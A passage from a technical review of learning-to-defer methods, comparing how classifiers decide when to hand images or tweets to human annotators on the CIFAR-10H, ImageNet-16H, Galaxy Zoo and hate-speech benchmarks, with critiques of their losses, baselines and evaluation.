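The pretrained network is probably a large part of the reason, because confidence comparison has to fit two networks, and this is less of a handicap if both start with useful features. Validation may also have helped. In 2023, the researchers kept each model from the training epoch with the highest system accuracy on the validation images, which selects against versions whose misplaced confidence leads to bad deferrals. Training also lasted only 20 epochs, compared with 200 in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments.

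The change in human answers should have favoured $L_{CE}$, because in 2023 every training image had a recorded answer and the loss didn't depend on imputed ones. The researchers also tuned the loss's $\alpha$ setting. $L_{CE}$ still finished 0.8 points behind confidence comparison, or 16 images in a test set of 2,000. Neither paper changes the network, the validation procedure and the supply of human answers one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

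In the 2023 benchmark, team training with $L_{RS}$ scores 96.9%, and confidence comparison scores 96.8%. The 0.1-point gain is two images in 2,000, and the results table has no error bars, so the two methods are best treated as tied.

$L_{RS}$ can easily reach a tie because tuning $\alpha$ can turn off most of the team training if it doesn't help on a dataset. The system then behaves like selective prediction. The other team-training methods did worse than both separately trained baselines. The one-vs-all loss scored 96.3%, and the mixture-of-experts loss scored 95.3%, about the same as always deferring.

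Even modelling the human added little. Confidence comparison, which includes a model of the human, differs by only 0.2 points from selective prediction, which doesn't. This is somewhat surprising, because Peterson and colleagues found that a classifier trained on single labels is a poor guide to human uncertainty. They measured the mismatch between a network's probabilities and the human votes by cross-entropy, where lower is better. For one network, VGG, it was 0.71 after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 0.34 after further training on the votes. The classifier's confidence therefore misses much of the information about where people disagree. But when people are right 95% of the time, knowing more about their few mistakes improves few deferral decisions.

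The votes can also improve the classifier directly. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 CIFAR-10H images at a time, once with the usual single labels and once with the full distribution of votes. On the 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 training set, using the votes raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On photographs of related but different objects, such as zebras for the class "horse", it raised average accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4%. The deferral experiments of 2020 and 2023 did not use this improvement, because they trained their classifiers on single targets. The benefit could be smaller for a stronger network, but a classifier trained on the votes would be a natural addition to the separately trained baselines.

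### Deferring to several annotators

Montreuil and colleagues let the system choose among 5, 10 or 20 individual CIFAR-10H workers, and repeated each experiment with five different draws of workers. They used 6,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The network was a pretrained ResNet-12 with frozen weights and a trainable linear layer on top.

A smoothed estimate for each class fills in the answers that a worker never gave. These estimates must affect testing as well as training, because one system deferred every test image and scoring it required an answer for each. Five workers labelled at most 1,000 of the 10,000 images between them, and 20 workers at most 4,000, so most of the answers used to score that system must have been estimates.

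The rule can make workers look like specialists by chance. Suppose every worker is 95% accurate on a certain class. The chance that a given worker gets all 20 of their images in that class right is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. With five workers, there is an 89% chance that at least one has a perfect record, and with 20 it is almost certain. If the filled-in answers follow these records, a system scores higher by sending the class to whoever was lucky. Smoothing reduces the problem by pulling extreme records towards the middle, but it does this to skilled workers' records as well as lucky ones.

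The test was meant to compare losses. Extending $L_{CE}$ to several people adds one deferral term for each person who is right. On CIFAR-10H nearly everyone is right on nearly every image, so with 20 workers a typical image has about 19 deferral terms and one term for the target. At the minimum, the loss divides every probability by $1+U$, where $U$ is the sum of the workers' chances of being right. With 20 workers who are each right 95% of the time, $1+U$ is 20. An answer that the classifier is certain of gets a probability of 5% and each worker gets 4.75%, so the decision to keep or defer depends on a difference of 0.25 percentage points. With one such worker, the two probabilities would be 51.3% and 48.7%.

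Montreuil and colleagues propose a "decoupled" loss that avoids this competition. The classifier has its own softmax probabilities $p$, and each worker $j$ has a separate estimate $u_j$ of their chance of being right:

$$L_{dec}=-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[t_j\log u_j+(1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the number of workers, $t_j$ is 1 if worker $j$ was right and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the estimates of the workers are learned relative to the classifier. The system decides whether to defer by comparing the highest $p$ with the highest $u_j$.

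This method had the highest system accuracy with 5, 10 and 20 workers. It classified about 52% of the images itself and deferred the rest. A model trained with a competing loss deferred every image, so its system accuracy was the same as the workers' accuracy, about 95.0%.

The losses also differed in how well they preserved the classifier. With ten workers, the classifier's accuracy on all images was:

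| Loss | Classifier accuracy, ten workers |
|---|---|
| Decoupled | 89.2 ± 0.3 |
| PiCCE (rewards one correct worker per image) | 89.0 ± 0.2 |
| $L_{CE}$, extended to several workers | 88.8 ± 0.1 |
| One-vs-all | 79.9 ± 20.3 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 74.7 ± 31.3 |

The top three methods are practically equal. The large spreads in the last two rows suggest that a run occasionally failed, rather than that all runs lost some accuracy. For one-vs-all, four runs at 89% and one at about 44% would produce this average and spread. For the asymmetric softmax, which estimates the workers' accuracy partly from the classifier's scores, the one low run would be at about 18%. With 20 workers, its average fell to 47.0%, so more than one of the five runs probably failed.

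In this experiment, the decoupled loss amounts to confidence comparison with one model per worker, although it looks like a single training objective. Its two parts share no trainable weights once the underlying network is fixed, so the workers' answers can't change what the classifier learns. The winning method is therefore a separately trained baseline. Team training, which lets human answers influence the classifier, did worse in this test, at least with the losses that Montreuil and colleagues included. They did not test $L_{RS}$, and fixing the network limited team training because only the final layer could adapt to the humans.

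## ImageNet-16H: noisy photographs at four levels of difficulty

ImageNet-16H is a harder test than CIFAR-10H, whose annotators are right about 95% of the time, leaving a deferral system little to improve. It contains 1,200 photographs, each distorted at four strengths of noise. At the strongest level, annotators were right only 60% of the time. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected the labels for *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, a study of when a human and a classifier together do better than two humans or two classifiers.

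### The photographs and their labels

The photographs come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They fall into 16 classes, such as bear, oven and truck, with 75 images in each. The target is the original ImageNet label.

The distortion is called phase noise. An image can be written as a sum of waves of different widths, and the phase of each wave determines where its light and dark bands fall. Steyvers and colleagues shifted the phases by random angles between $-\omega$ and $\omega$, with $\omega$ set to 80, 95, 110 or 125 degrees. This breaks up the outlines of objects but keeps the overall mix of coarse and fine detail.

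The result is 4,800 images, and 145 people classified 200 of them each. They gave 28,997 labels in total, at least six for every image. They also rated their confidence in each label as low, medium or high.

The dataset has too few labels per person to model individuals. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) count between 33 and 74 images per person at each noise level in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, or about two to five per class. At level 95, individual accuracy averages 85.9% with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. With 50 images per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, so the real differences between people have a standard deviation of nearly 7 points. Some people are clearly more accurate than others, but there are too few labels per class to tell which classes each person labels best.

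### Four balances between human and classifier

Noise makes the task harder for people and classifiers, but not equally. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) measured both for *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, using two standard image networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet:

| Noise level | Human accuracy | VGG-19 accuracy | GoogLeNet accuracy |
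|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 85.5% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 87.4% | 82.8% |
| 110 | 77.0% | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| 125 | 60.2% | 77.9% | 72.9% |

Human accuracy falls by 30 points from the lowest noise level (80) to the highest (125), while VGG-19's falls by only 11. The human is slightly more accurate than VGG-19 at level 80 and almost 18 points less accurate at level 125. Every level uses the same photographs, so the benchmark provides four different gaps in accuracy between human and classifier, and differences between the levels can't come from different subjects in the pictures.

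Deferring to a person who is less accurate on average can still help, because that person may recognise images that the classifier gets wrong. Steyvers and colleagues show some photographs that all six people recognised with high confidence while at most one of five classifiers did. They also show photographs that at least four of the five classifiers got right and at most one of the six people did.

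Human and classifier errors may overlap more as the noise increases. Kerrigan and colleagues measured how much a human's answer helps predict the classifier's answer once the target is known. This conditional mutual information is zero if the two make mistakes independently. For VGG-19 it rises from 0.12 at level 80 to 0.31 at level 125, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for networks on CIFAR-10H. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because mistakes are more varied at high noise, and such estimates are too high when the data are spread thinly over many combinations of answers. But a second check, using the classifier's probabilities, also found some dependence at the higher noise levels.

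### The 2023 deferral results

Mozannar and colleagues treated each noise level as a separate task with one recorded label per image. They used a pretrained DenseNet121 as the classifier and trained only its last layer. The 70-10-20 split leaves 840 images for training, 120 for validation and 240 for testing. Each test image accounts for 0.42 percentage points of system accuracy, and each validation image accounts for 0.83.

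System accuracy, averaged over five random splits, was:

| Method | Level 80 | Level 95 | Level 110 | Level 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{RS}$ | 91.2% | 86.5% | 80.2% | 75.5% |
| $L_{CE}$ | 90.8% | 87.2% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| One-vs-all | 90.9% | 87.2% | 79.1% | 73.2% |
| Mixture of experts | 90.4% | 86.1% | 76.1% | 60.4% |
| Selective prediction | 91.0% | 87.5% | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Confidence comparison | 90.8% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 74.3% |

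Selective prediction is the better of the two separately trained baselines at every level. Team training with $L_{RS}$ differs from it by +0.2, −1.0, −0.7 and −0.1 points, an average of −0.4. Even choosing the best team-training loss at each level from the test scores, which favours team training, gives an average difference of −0.2.

Most of these differences are too small to interpret, including the one between $L_{RS}$ and selective prediction, which are best treated as tied. Suppose two systems are equally good overall, but on 24 of the 240 test images one is right and the other is wrong. By chance alone, the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of about 2 points on one split. Averaging over five splits would reduce this to 0.9 points if the splits were independent, but they share images, so the true figure is higher.

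At level 125, some differences are large enough to matter. $L_{CE}$ scored 4.9 points below selective prediction, or about 12 images per test set, and one-vs-all scored 2.4 points below. At level 80, both were within 0.2 points of selective prediction. With this little data, the choice of loss matters most when the human is weak, probably because unnecessary deferrals then cause more errors. $L_{RS}$ avoids the drop, but perhaps only because its tuning can turn off most of the team training.

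Predicting the human's accuracy didn't help either. Confidence comparison scored below selective prediction at all four levels, by 0.2 to 1.7 points, though the four results are not independent because they come from the same photographs. One plausible reason is that the model of the human is trained on only 840 labels, about 84 of them mistakes at level 80. Another is that confidence comparison needs the classifier's probabilities to be accurate, and noise makes this harder. For VGG-19, Kerrigan and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 8.5 points at level 80 and 11.8 points at level 125.

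Suppose the classifier's confidence on a group of images is 80%, but its accuracy is 68% and the human's is 75%. The system should defer, but confidence comparison leaves these images to the classifier because 80 is more than 75. Selective prediction is less vulnerable because tuning sets a higher threshold when the classifier is overconfident.

Team training probably didn't do better here because the classifier's main limitation is a lack of data, and sending some images to the human doesn't give it more. Although the network has only one trainable layer, DenseNet121 passes 1,024 features to that layer. A linear layer of this size can usually fit all 840 training images, including those the human gets right.

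A better classifier would have raised accuracy more than any choice of deferral method. At noise level 110, VGG-19 alone scored 84.5% in the experiments of Kerrigan and colleagues, while the best deferral system in the 2023 benchmark scored 80.9%. At level 125, the figures were 77.9% and 75.6%. The test images differed, but so did the amount of training data, since VGG-19 was trained on ImageNet's full training set. The benchmark can still compare deferral methods on a fixed network, but its scores don't measure how well a human and a good classifier could do together on these photographs.

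### The collapse of the mixture-of-experts loss

The mixture-of-experts loss scored 60.4% at level 125, about 15 points below selective prediction. Human accuracy at that level is 60.2%, so the system was probably deferring nearly every image. The scores at the other levels fit this explanation because they are also close to human accuracy, at 90.4%, 86.1% and 76.1% against 90.0%, 85.9% and 77.0%. At level 80 the human is about as accurate as any available alternative, so a system that always defers still scores well, and the failure becomes obvious only when human accuracy is low.

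A likely cause is that the loss weights the classifier's errors by the probability that the system keeps the image. At the start of training, a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 16 classes has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 16\approx 2.8$. The human's average error, even at level 125, is 0.4. The rejector can therefore lower the loss quickly by sending images to the human. This reduces the weight on the classifier's errors, so the classifier learns more slowly, which further favors sending images to the human.

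Using the same loss, Mozannar and Sontag saw the opposite failure, a system that never deferred. The same feedback could explain both failures. Either the classifier or the human has the lower loss early in training and so receives more of the images, and the classifier improves only on images it receives.

### Deferral without training

Bary and colleagues propose a method that trains neither the classifier nor the rejector. It uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. For each calibration image, whose target is known, the method computes a score that is high when the model gave the target a low probability. It then picks a cut-off that is higher than a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score is below the cut-off. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the set contains the target for about 95%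 of images.

If the set has exactly one label, the model answers. Otherwise, the system defers to the person who best distinguishes between the labels in the set. For the set {cat, dog}, it calculates each person's accuracy on past images of cats and dogs that they labeled "cat" or "dog". Someone who confuses ovens with clocks can therefore still be the best choice for this set.

Bary and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-16H with 40 random splits, using 1,000 images for calibration and 200 for testing. The best result for each model was:

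| Model | Model alone | With deferral | Gain over the model alone | Human answers per 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.59% | 98.09% | 0.50 points | 7 |
| VGG-11 | 97.51% | 98.56% | 1.05 points | 11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.14% | 99.40% | 0.26 points | 4 |

These systems score far higher than the 2023 ones, but their models had the easier task of classifying the original photographs, without noise. The human labels came from the versions at noise level 95. The 98.56% therefore can't be compared with selective prediction's 87.5% at that level. The mismatch also put the people at a disadvantage, since they would probably have corrected more of the models' errors if they had seen the clean photographs.

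The largest gain, 1.05 points, is about two images in 200. VGG-11 makes about five errors on a test set of this size, so the system fixed roughly two of them with 11 human answers, which is an efficient use of people's time. However, Bary and colleagues tried more than 100 values of $\alpha$ and reported the accuracy at the best one, so the gains are probably somewhat too high.

Choosing the right person accounts for much of the improvement. With VGG-11 and the same scoring rule, deferring to a random person gave 97.76%, deferring to the person with the highest overall accuracy gave 98.15%, and choosing by the labels in the set gave 98.56%. The method is a new kind of separately trained baseline, so none of this gain comes from team training, and the experiment has no team-trained system to compare it with.

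### Combining answers is a different task

Much of the research on ImageNet-16H combines the human's answer with the classifier's instead of choosing between them in advance. Kerrigan and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. Let $m$ be the human's answer, $p_k(x)$ the classifier's probability for class $k$ after a correction for overconfidence, and $\varphi_{mk}$ the probability that a person answers $m$ when the target is $k$. The combined probability is

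$$\Pr(y=k\mid m,x)=\frac{\varphi_{mk}\,p_k(x)}{\sum_{j}\varphi_{mj}\,p_j(x)}.$$

The method for combining human and classifier predictions assumes that, given the true label, the two make mistakes independently. With VGG-19 as the classifier, the combination is right on 94.0%, 92.1%, 88.4% and 80.4% of images at the four noise levels. These scores are 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points higher than the better of the human and VGG-19 alone.

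The combination has an advantage over a deferral system because it can use the human's answer to decide how far to trust that answer. Suppose the classifier gives an image a probability of 55% for "bear", 40% for "dog" and 0.1% for "knife". The human is right 77% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other 15 classes. A deferral system using these figures passes the image to the human, since 77% is higher than 55%, and has to accept whatever answer comes back. If the human answers "dog", the combination also chooses "dog". If the human clicks "knife" by mistake, the combination still chooses "bear", because the classifier's probability for "knife" is too low for the human's answer to outweigh.

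This advantage takes more human time, because the combination needs a human answer for every image, while a deferral system needs one only for the images it passes to a person. The scores also don't measure the effect of training a classifier to work with people, since Kerrigan and colleagues kept each classifier fixed.

The confidence ratings are also useful for combination. Steyvers and colleagues found that removing the ratings from their full model lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points, depending on the noise level. A rejector can't use a rating this way, because the person gives it with the answer, after the system has deferred. The ratings could still help in training, as a rough substitute for the human probabilities that differentiable triage lacked in the 2023 benchmark.

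Prediction sets can also support a person directly. In some of the systems that Bary and colleagues review, the model shows the person a short list of labels, and the person must choose from it. The person again answers every case, so a higher score means that the list helped them, but it doesn't measure how well a system decides when to defer. Recorded labels are also a weaker substitute for a person's answers here, because the ImageNet-16H participants chose from all 16 classes. Someone who answered "dog" might have answered differently if the list had offered only "bear" and "cat". A researcher has to model that choice, so the human is partly simulated.

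## Galaxy Zoo: galaxy shapes judged by volunteers

Galaxy Zoo is an online project in which volunteers classify telescope images of galaxies by shape, and astronomers use the answers to study how galaxies evolve. The deferral benchmarks built from it have more than 30 votes per image, compared with about 51 in CIFAR-10H and at least six in ImageNet-16H. Galaxy Zoo lacks the separate labels that researchers can score votes against in those two datasets, so its benchmarks use the volunteers' consensus as the target.

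### The votes and the consensus

Volunteers work through a tree of questions. One asks whether the galaxy is smooth, has features or a disk, or is a star or an image artefact. The project's second phase covered 304,122 galaxies and collected about 60 million answers over 14 months, according to *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), a paper on classifying galaxies with neural networks. *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks* (2018) uses over 14 million classifications from this phase by 83,943 people, or about 170 each. As with CIFAR-10H, this is too few to learn much about a typical volunteer.

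The same 2018 paper sets a galaxy's target label to "Featured" if "features or disk" and "star or artefact" together have a larger share of the votes than "smooth", and to "Not" otherwise. Other ways of turning the same votes into labels changed how well the paper's own classification system appeared to perform.

The Galaxy Zoo team advises against this kind of rounding. In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021), which covers a later set of 314,000 galaxies, the team recommends using the full vote shares and expects a clearly correct label only where one answer has more than 80% of the votes. A deferral benchmark needs a target for every image, so it has to round even a 16–14 split.

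The consensus also describes the image rather than the galaxy. If the arms of a distant spiral are too faint to see, volunteers will reasonably call it smooth. Astronomers can correct for this by estimating how people would have voted had the galaxy been closer. A deferral benchmark that uses the corrected votes as its target would mark volunteers wrong for accurately reporting what they saw, but one that uses the uncorrected votes can't detect a mistake that most volunteers share.

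A consensus target gives a classifier an advantage over any single volunteer. Suppose 31 people label an image, and each has a 70% chance of answering "smooth". The majority answer is then "smooth" 99% of the time, so a classifier that answers "smooth" for images like this is almost always right, while one volunteer is right only 70% of the time. The classifier only has to predict the most popular answer, so it can outscore a volunteer without being better at recognising galaxies.

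The volunteer has the advantage only when people are evenly divided, because the volunteer's own vote counts towards the majority. In that case, a volunteer agrees with the majority 75% of the time with three votes and 57% of the time with 31.

### The five-class and two-class versions

Deferral researchers have used two different benchmarks called Galaxy Zoo. Wilder and colleagues used the five-class version. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) used a two-class version in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, and Verma and Nalisnick followed their setup.

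| | Five-class version | Two-class version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | visual features extracted in earlier work | the image itself |
| Cases | 10,000 for training, 4,000 for testing | 10,000, of which 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing |
| Target | consensus of more than 30 volunteers | most popular answer among 30 or more volunteers |
| Human | one volunteer's label | a random draw from the vote shares |
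| Classifier | network with one or two layers | 50-layer residual network |

The two classes are "spiral" and "early type", the astronomers' name for smooth, rounded galaxies. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) uses a similar question, whether a galaxy is smooth or not, in a study where new participants classify deferred galaxies.

Results from one version say little about the other, because the classifiers differ greatly in size as well as in the number of classes.

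### Fixed and joint training

Wilder and colleagues compare team training, which they call *joint* training, with *fixed* training, in which they train the classifier first and leave it unchanged while the system learns when to ask a volunteer. They count each error as a loss of 1 and each question to a volunteer as a loss of $c$, which is between 0 and 0.2. The total loss is the error rate plus $c$ times the share of cases on which the system asks.

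They tested two families of methods. The *discriminative* family has a classifier with probabilities $p_k(x)$ and a second output $q(x)$ for how strongly the system leans towards asking. In joint training, the two learn together from a blend of the classifier's answer and the volunteer's. If cross-entropy measures the error, the loss is

$$L=-\log\big[(1-q)\,p_y+q\,\mathbb{1}[m=y]\big]+c\,q,$$

where $m$ is the volunteer's answer and $y$ the consensus. When $q$ is close to 1 and the volunteer is right, the classifier's answer hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates on the other cases. After training, the system asks a volunteer if $q$ is larger than $(1-q)$ times the classifier's highest probability.

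This loss is almost the same as the realizable surrogate $L_{RS}$, published three years later. If $q$ is the probability on deferral and $(1-q)p_k$ the probability on answer $k$, then $L$ without the query cost is exactly half of $L_{RS}$, and the two deferral rules are identical. Mozannar and colleagues nevertheless group Wilder and colleagues' method with the mixture-of-experts losses that had failed in earlier tests. Wilder and colleagues did try such a loss, but they found that it often made training unstable and used the blended version instead.

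The *decision-theoretic* family estimates what a volunteer's answer would be worth. It uses three networks, which predict the consensus from the galaxy's features, the volunteer's answer from the features, and the consensus from both the features and the volunteer's answer. If all errors cost the same, the expected values of not asking and of asking are

$$u_{\text{no}}=\max_k \Pr(y=k\mid x),\qquad u_{\text{ask}}=\sum_m \Pr(m\mid x)\,\max_k \Pr(y=k\mid x,m)-c,$$

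and the system asks when $u_{\text{ask}}$ is larger.

If a galaxy is one of two shapes, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the system is right 60% of the time without asking a volunteer. If it asks a volunteer who is right 85% of the time whichever shape it is, its best choice is always the volunteer's answer, so asking is worth up to 0.25. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, asking the same volunteer is worth nothing, because the likely shape would still be the better answer even if the volunteer chose the other one, with odds of $0.9\times0.15$ to $0.1\times0.85$.

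In the fixed version, each network learns its own prediction task. In the joint version, all three learn together from the team's total loss, with smooth approximations replacing the maximum and the yes-or-no decision to ask. A separate step regularly corrects the predicted probabilities, because the calculation depends on them. The system can overrule the volunteer after asking, so this family is not strictly learning to defer.

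### The gain from joint training

For the decision-theoretic methods, joint training changed the total loss on Galaxy Zoo as follows:

| Network | Average reduction in total loss | Range over query costs |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Two layers, 100 hidden units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |

A one-layer network has no hidden units, so it can separate classes only with straight boundaries. Its large gain fits the theory that a limited classifier benefits most from specializing in part of the task. Adding a second layer removed most of the gain, but doubling the hidden units made almost no further difference.

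On Galaxy Zoo, joint training helped the discriminative methods more when the model was larger, reducing their total loss by 10–15% with one layer and by 29% with two. Only the decision-theoretic methods support the paper's overall conclusion on this dataset that joint training matters more for smaller models.

The 39% figure also depends on a weak baseline. Each joint system is compared with a fixed system of the same size, but someone with 10,000 training cases could use a two-layer network instead. Some of the gain may come from better decisions about when to ask a human, because joint training changes the networks that make those decisions as well as the classifier. The comparison includes no selective prediction baseline.

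Model selection could also have favoured joint training. Wilder and colleagues trained several versions of each joint model with different weights on errors and queries, and plotted the version with the lowest total loss at each query cost. They don't describe a validation set for this choice. If they used test loss, the results somewhat overstate how well joint training performs, although with 4,000 test cases the effect is probably small compared with a 29% reduction.

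These reductions are hard to convert into points of system accuracy because the paper shows the absolute losses only as curves. Always asking a volunteer produced more than twice the loss of any other method, so a single volunteer's label was a poor substitute for the volunteers' consensus.

Joint training was also more useful when some errors counted more than others, but Wilder and colleagues tested this only on pathology slides, where they counted a missed cancer as two errors.

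### Where the joint model gives up accuracy

Wilder and colleagues analyzed results by class for the two-layer decision-theoretic system with 50 hidden units, at a query cost of 0.1. Over 70% of the galaxies belong to class 1, which is easy for the classifier. Compared with the fixed system, the joint system queried volunteers less often about class 1 and more often about the classes that are hard for the classifier. The combined team of classifier and volunteers became more accurate on classes 2 and 3 and no less accurate on class 1.

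On class 3, the jointly trained classifier made more errors than the fixed one when it worked alone, but fewer when it worked with volunteers. The joint system asked volunteers slightly more often, but Wilder and colleagues say this can't by itself explain the improvement. The system seems to have identified the class 3 galaxies where asking helps most, and given up accuracy on those. The class 3 result is better evidence for joint training than the total loss alone, because it shows the team improving where the classifier got worse.

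### Differentiable triage and the vote shares

Okati and colleagues proposed *differentiable triage*, which trains the classifier only on the cases it should keep. They show that the best rule for any given classifier is to defer the cases where the classifier's expected loss exceeds the human's by the most, up to a limit $b$ on the share of cases deferred.

They also derive when a classifier trained to work alone can be improved for the team. At its optimum, the gradients of the loss over all cases sum to zero. If the gradients over the deferred cases don't sum to zero, neither do those over the cases the classifier keeps, so a small change to the classifier would improve its answers on the kept cases.

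The training procedure repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the classifier's loss minus the human's loss for each training case in a small batch.
2. Keep the share $1-b$ of cases with the lowest difference, or every case where the classifier has the lower loss, if there are more of those.
3. Update the classifier on these cases only.

This procedure needs the target and the human's loss, which the system doesn't have for a new image. So after training the classifier, Okati and colleagues train a second network to predict from the image whether the procedure would have deferred it.

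The human's loss is $-\log \Pr(m=y\mid x)$, and the probability comes from the votes. If 24 of 30 volunteers chose the target, the probability is 80% and the loss is 0.22. Researchers can't replace the volunteers with their average answer, because averaging removes individual errors. If two people estimate a length of 5 metres as 4 and 6, their average is right although both are wrong. On Galaxy Zoo, averaging would remove every error, because the majority answer is the target.

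Okati and colleagues tested the full range of limits on deferral. Their method, at a limit of $b=0.6$, had the lowest test error of any method at any limit. Their baselines included $L_{CE}$, selective prediction, and a classifier trained alone and then paired with a second network that chooses between it and the human. The last is a strong baseline because it also accounts for where volunteers go wrong. The paper reports the errors only as curves, without stating the gain in points. Picking the best limit from the test results also makes every method look slightly better than it would on new images.

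Verma and Nalisnick got a different ranking on the same kind of data. Averaged over six random seeds, their one-vs-all loss did best on Galaxy Zoo, ahead of differentiable triage and $L_{CE}$. It did better than differentiable triage even though it learned from a single sampled answer per image, while differentiable triage had the vote shares. These results, too, are curves without listed values.

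The separately trained baseline in that comparison was weaker. Verma and Nalisnick corrected the classifier's confidence before using it for selective prediction, but they required this baseline to defer as many images as the limit allowed, while the one-vs-all system could defer fewer. At high limits, the baseline therefore had to pass images to volunteers even when the classifier was more likely to be right. Verma and Nalisnick also left out the classifier with a second network that Okati and colleagues had included, and didn't tune $\alpha$ in $L_{CE}$.

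### One label instead of thirty

Differentiable triage goes wrong when each case has only one human label. The recorded human is then either certainly right, with a loss of 0, or certainly wrong, with an infinite loss that the program has to cap at some large number. Take an image with 24 of 30 votes for "smooth", and a classifier that gives "smooth" a probability of 90%. With no limit on deferral, the method treats the image as follows:

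| Human data for the image | Human's loss | Classifier's loss | Who gets the image in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of votes for "smooth" | 0.22 | 0.11 | classifier |
| One label, "smooth" | 0 | 0.11 | human |
| One label, "spiral" | very large | 0.11 | classifier |

The method correctly leaves the image to the classifier when it uses the vote share, but when it uses a single label, the decision depends on which volunteer's answer was recorded, and the image goes to the human four times out of five.

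The classifier's accuracy no longer affects the choice, because its loss is always above 0 and below the cap. The classifier therefore trains only on cases that the human got wrong. If the human is right 95% of the time, as in CIFAR-10H, that leaves about 350 of 7,000 training images. The second network has a similar problem, since it learns to predict whether the human is right rather than whether the human is *more likely* to be right than the classifier. A limit on deferral helps by giving the classifier more cases, but which cases it gets still depends on the recorded answer.

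This explains the method's poor results in the 2023 benchmark. A researcher could first train a model to estimate the human's probabilities from single labels, but errors in that model would affect which training cases are chosen.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods, including differentiable triage, on a version of Galaxy Zoo with single labels instead of vote shares. Even with the most accurate system, the classifier was more accurate than the human on the deferred images when coverage was below 70%, so deferring lowered accuracy. At target coverages of 80% and 90%, the human was 6.8 and 9.6 points more accurate on the deferred images, which raised accuracy over all images by about 1.4 and 1.0 points compared with the classifier alone. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the study's 665 tests, and an ordinary deferral rule without team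 training might have achieved some of each gain.

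## Hate-speech data: three votes per tweet

The hate-speech benchmark usually has three votes behind each target, one of which is the human's answer, compared with 30 or more votes in the Galaxy Zoo benchmarks. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected the votes for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* to train a classifier that separates hate speech from language that is only offensive. Deferral researchers have since used these tweets to test both simulated experts and experts whose answers are recorded labels.

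### The tweets and their votes

Davidson and colleagues started with a list from the website Hatebase of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had tweeted these terms, collected 85.4 million tweets from those users, and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower sorted each tweet into one of three classes: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The workers had a written definition of hate speech and instructions to consider the context, because an offensive word alone doesn't make a tweet hate speech.

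At least three people coded each tweet, and the majority answer became its label. Tweets with no majority, such as those with one vote for each class, got no label. That left 24,802 labeled tweets, though Mozannar and Sontag count 24,783 in the version they used. Davidson and colleagues don't report how many tweets received more than three votes, but they give agreement as "2/3" or "3/3", which suggests that three was the usual number.

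Their figures also show how often the coders were unanimous. The last column below is the accuracy to expect from a randomly chosen voter if every tweet had exactly three votes:

| Majority label | Share of tweets | Share with a unanimous vote | Expected accuracy of a random voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | 75% |
| Offensive | 76% | 53% | 90% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | 90% |

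Over all labelled tweets, a randomly chosen voter would match the target about 89% of the time. Hate speech is the most contested class, with unanimous votes on only about a quarter of its tweets. It is also so rare that missing all of it would lower system accuracy by only about 5 points.

### The limit that three votes set

If three people vote and there is a majority, either two or all three of them chose the target. A random voter therefore matches the target with probability 2/3 or 1, so the benchmark contains no tweet on which the human is expected to do badly. Tweets that split the voters three ways, on which a random voter would have done worst, have no label. With more votes, the lowest probability can fall somewhat, to 60% for a 3–2 vote, but it stays above 50% as long as the target has more than half the votes.

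The rejector's only input is the text, so it has to estimate the human's accuracy from similar tweets. This estimate is an average of 1s and 2/3s, so it can't be below 2/3. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate and its best answer has a probability below 2/3, the system should always defer, even without a model of the human.

This floor is partly due to the human's vote counting toward the target label. Even if all three coders guessed at random among the three classes, a randomly chosen coder would match the majority on 71% of the tweets that had one.

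The tweets that the human labels least accurately are probably also hard for the classifier. Davidson and colleagues' classifier labelled about 90% of tweets correctly overall but only 61% of the hate speech, where a random voter would score about 75%. The classifier's figures may be somewhat too high, because the final model was trained on the whole dataset. The pattern suggests that a threshold on the classifier's confidence will find many of the tweets worth deferring, and that there are few cases like the non-pigmented melanomas, where the classifier is unsure but the human is worse.

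### A simulated expert whose accuracy depends on dialect

Mozannar and Sontag didn't use the recorded votes as the human's answers. They used a language model to estimate whether each tweet was in African-American English (AAE), and simulated an expert whose accuracy depended on the result. They tested three versions of this expert with a classifier that was right on 88.26% of tweets by itself. The results, averaged over five random splits, were:

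| Expert's approximate accuracy on AAE / other tweets | Expert alone | $L_{CE}$ | Confidence comparison | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 89.76% | 93.36% | 93.22% | 93.57% |
| 75% / 90% | 84.28% | 92.91% | 92.42% | 93.22% |
| 90% / 75% | 80.4% | 90.42% | 90.60% | 91.09% |

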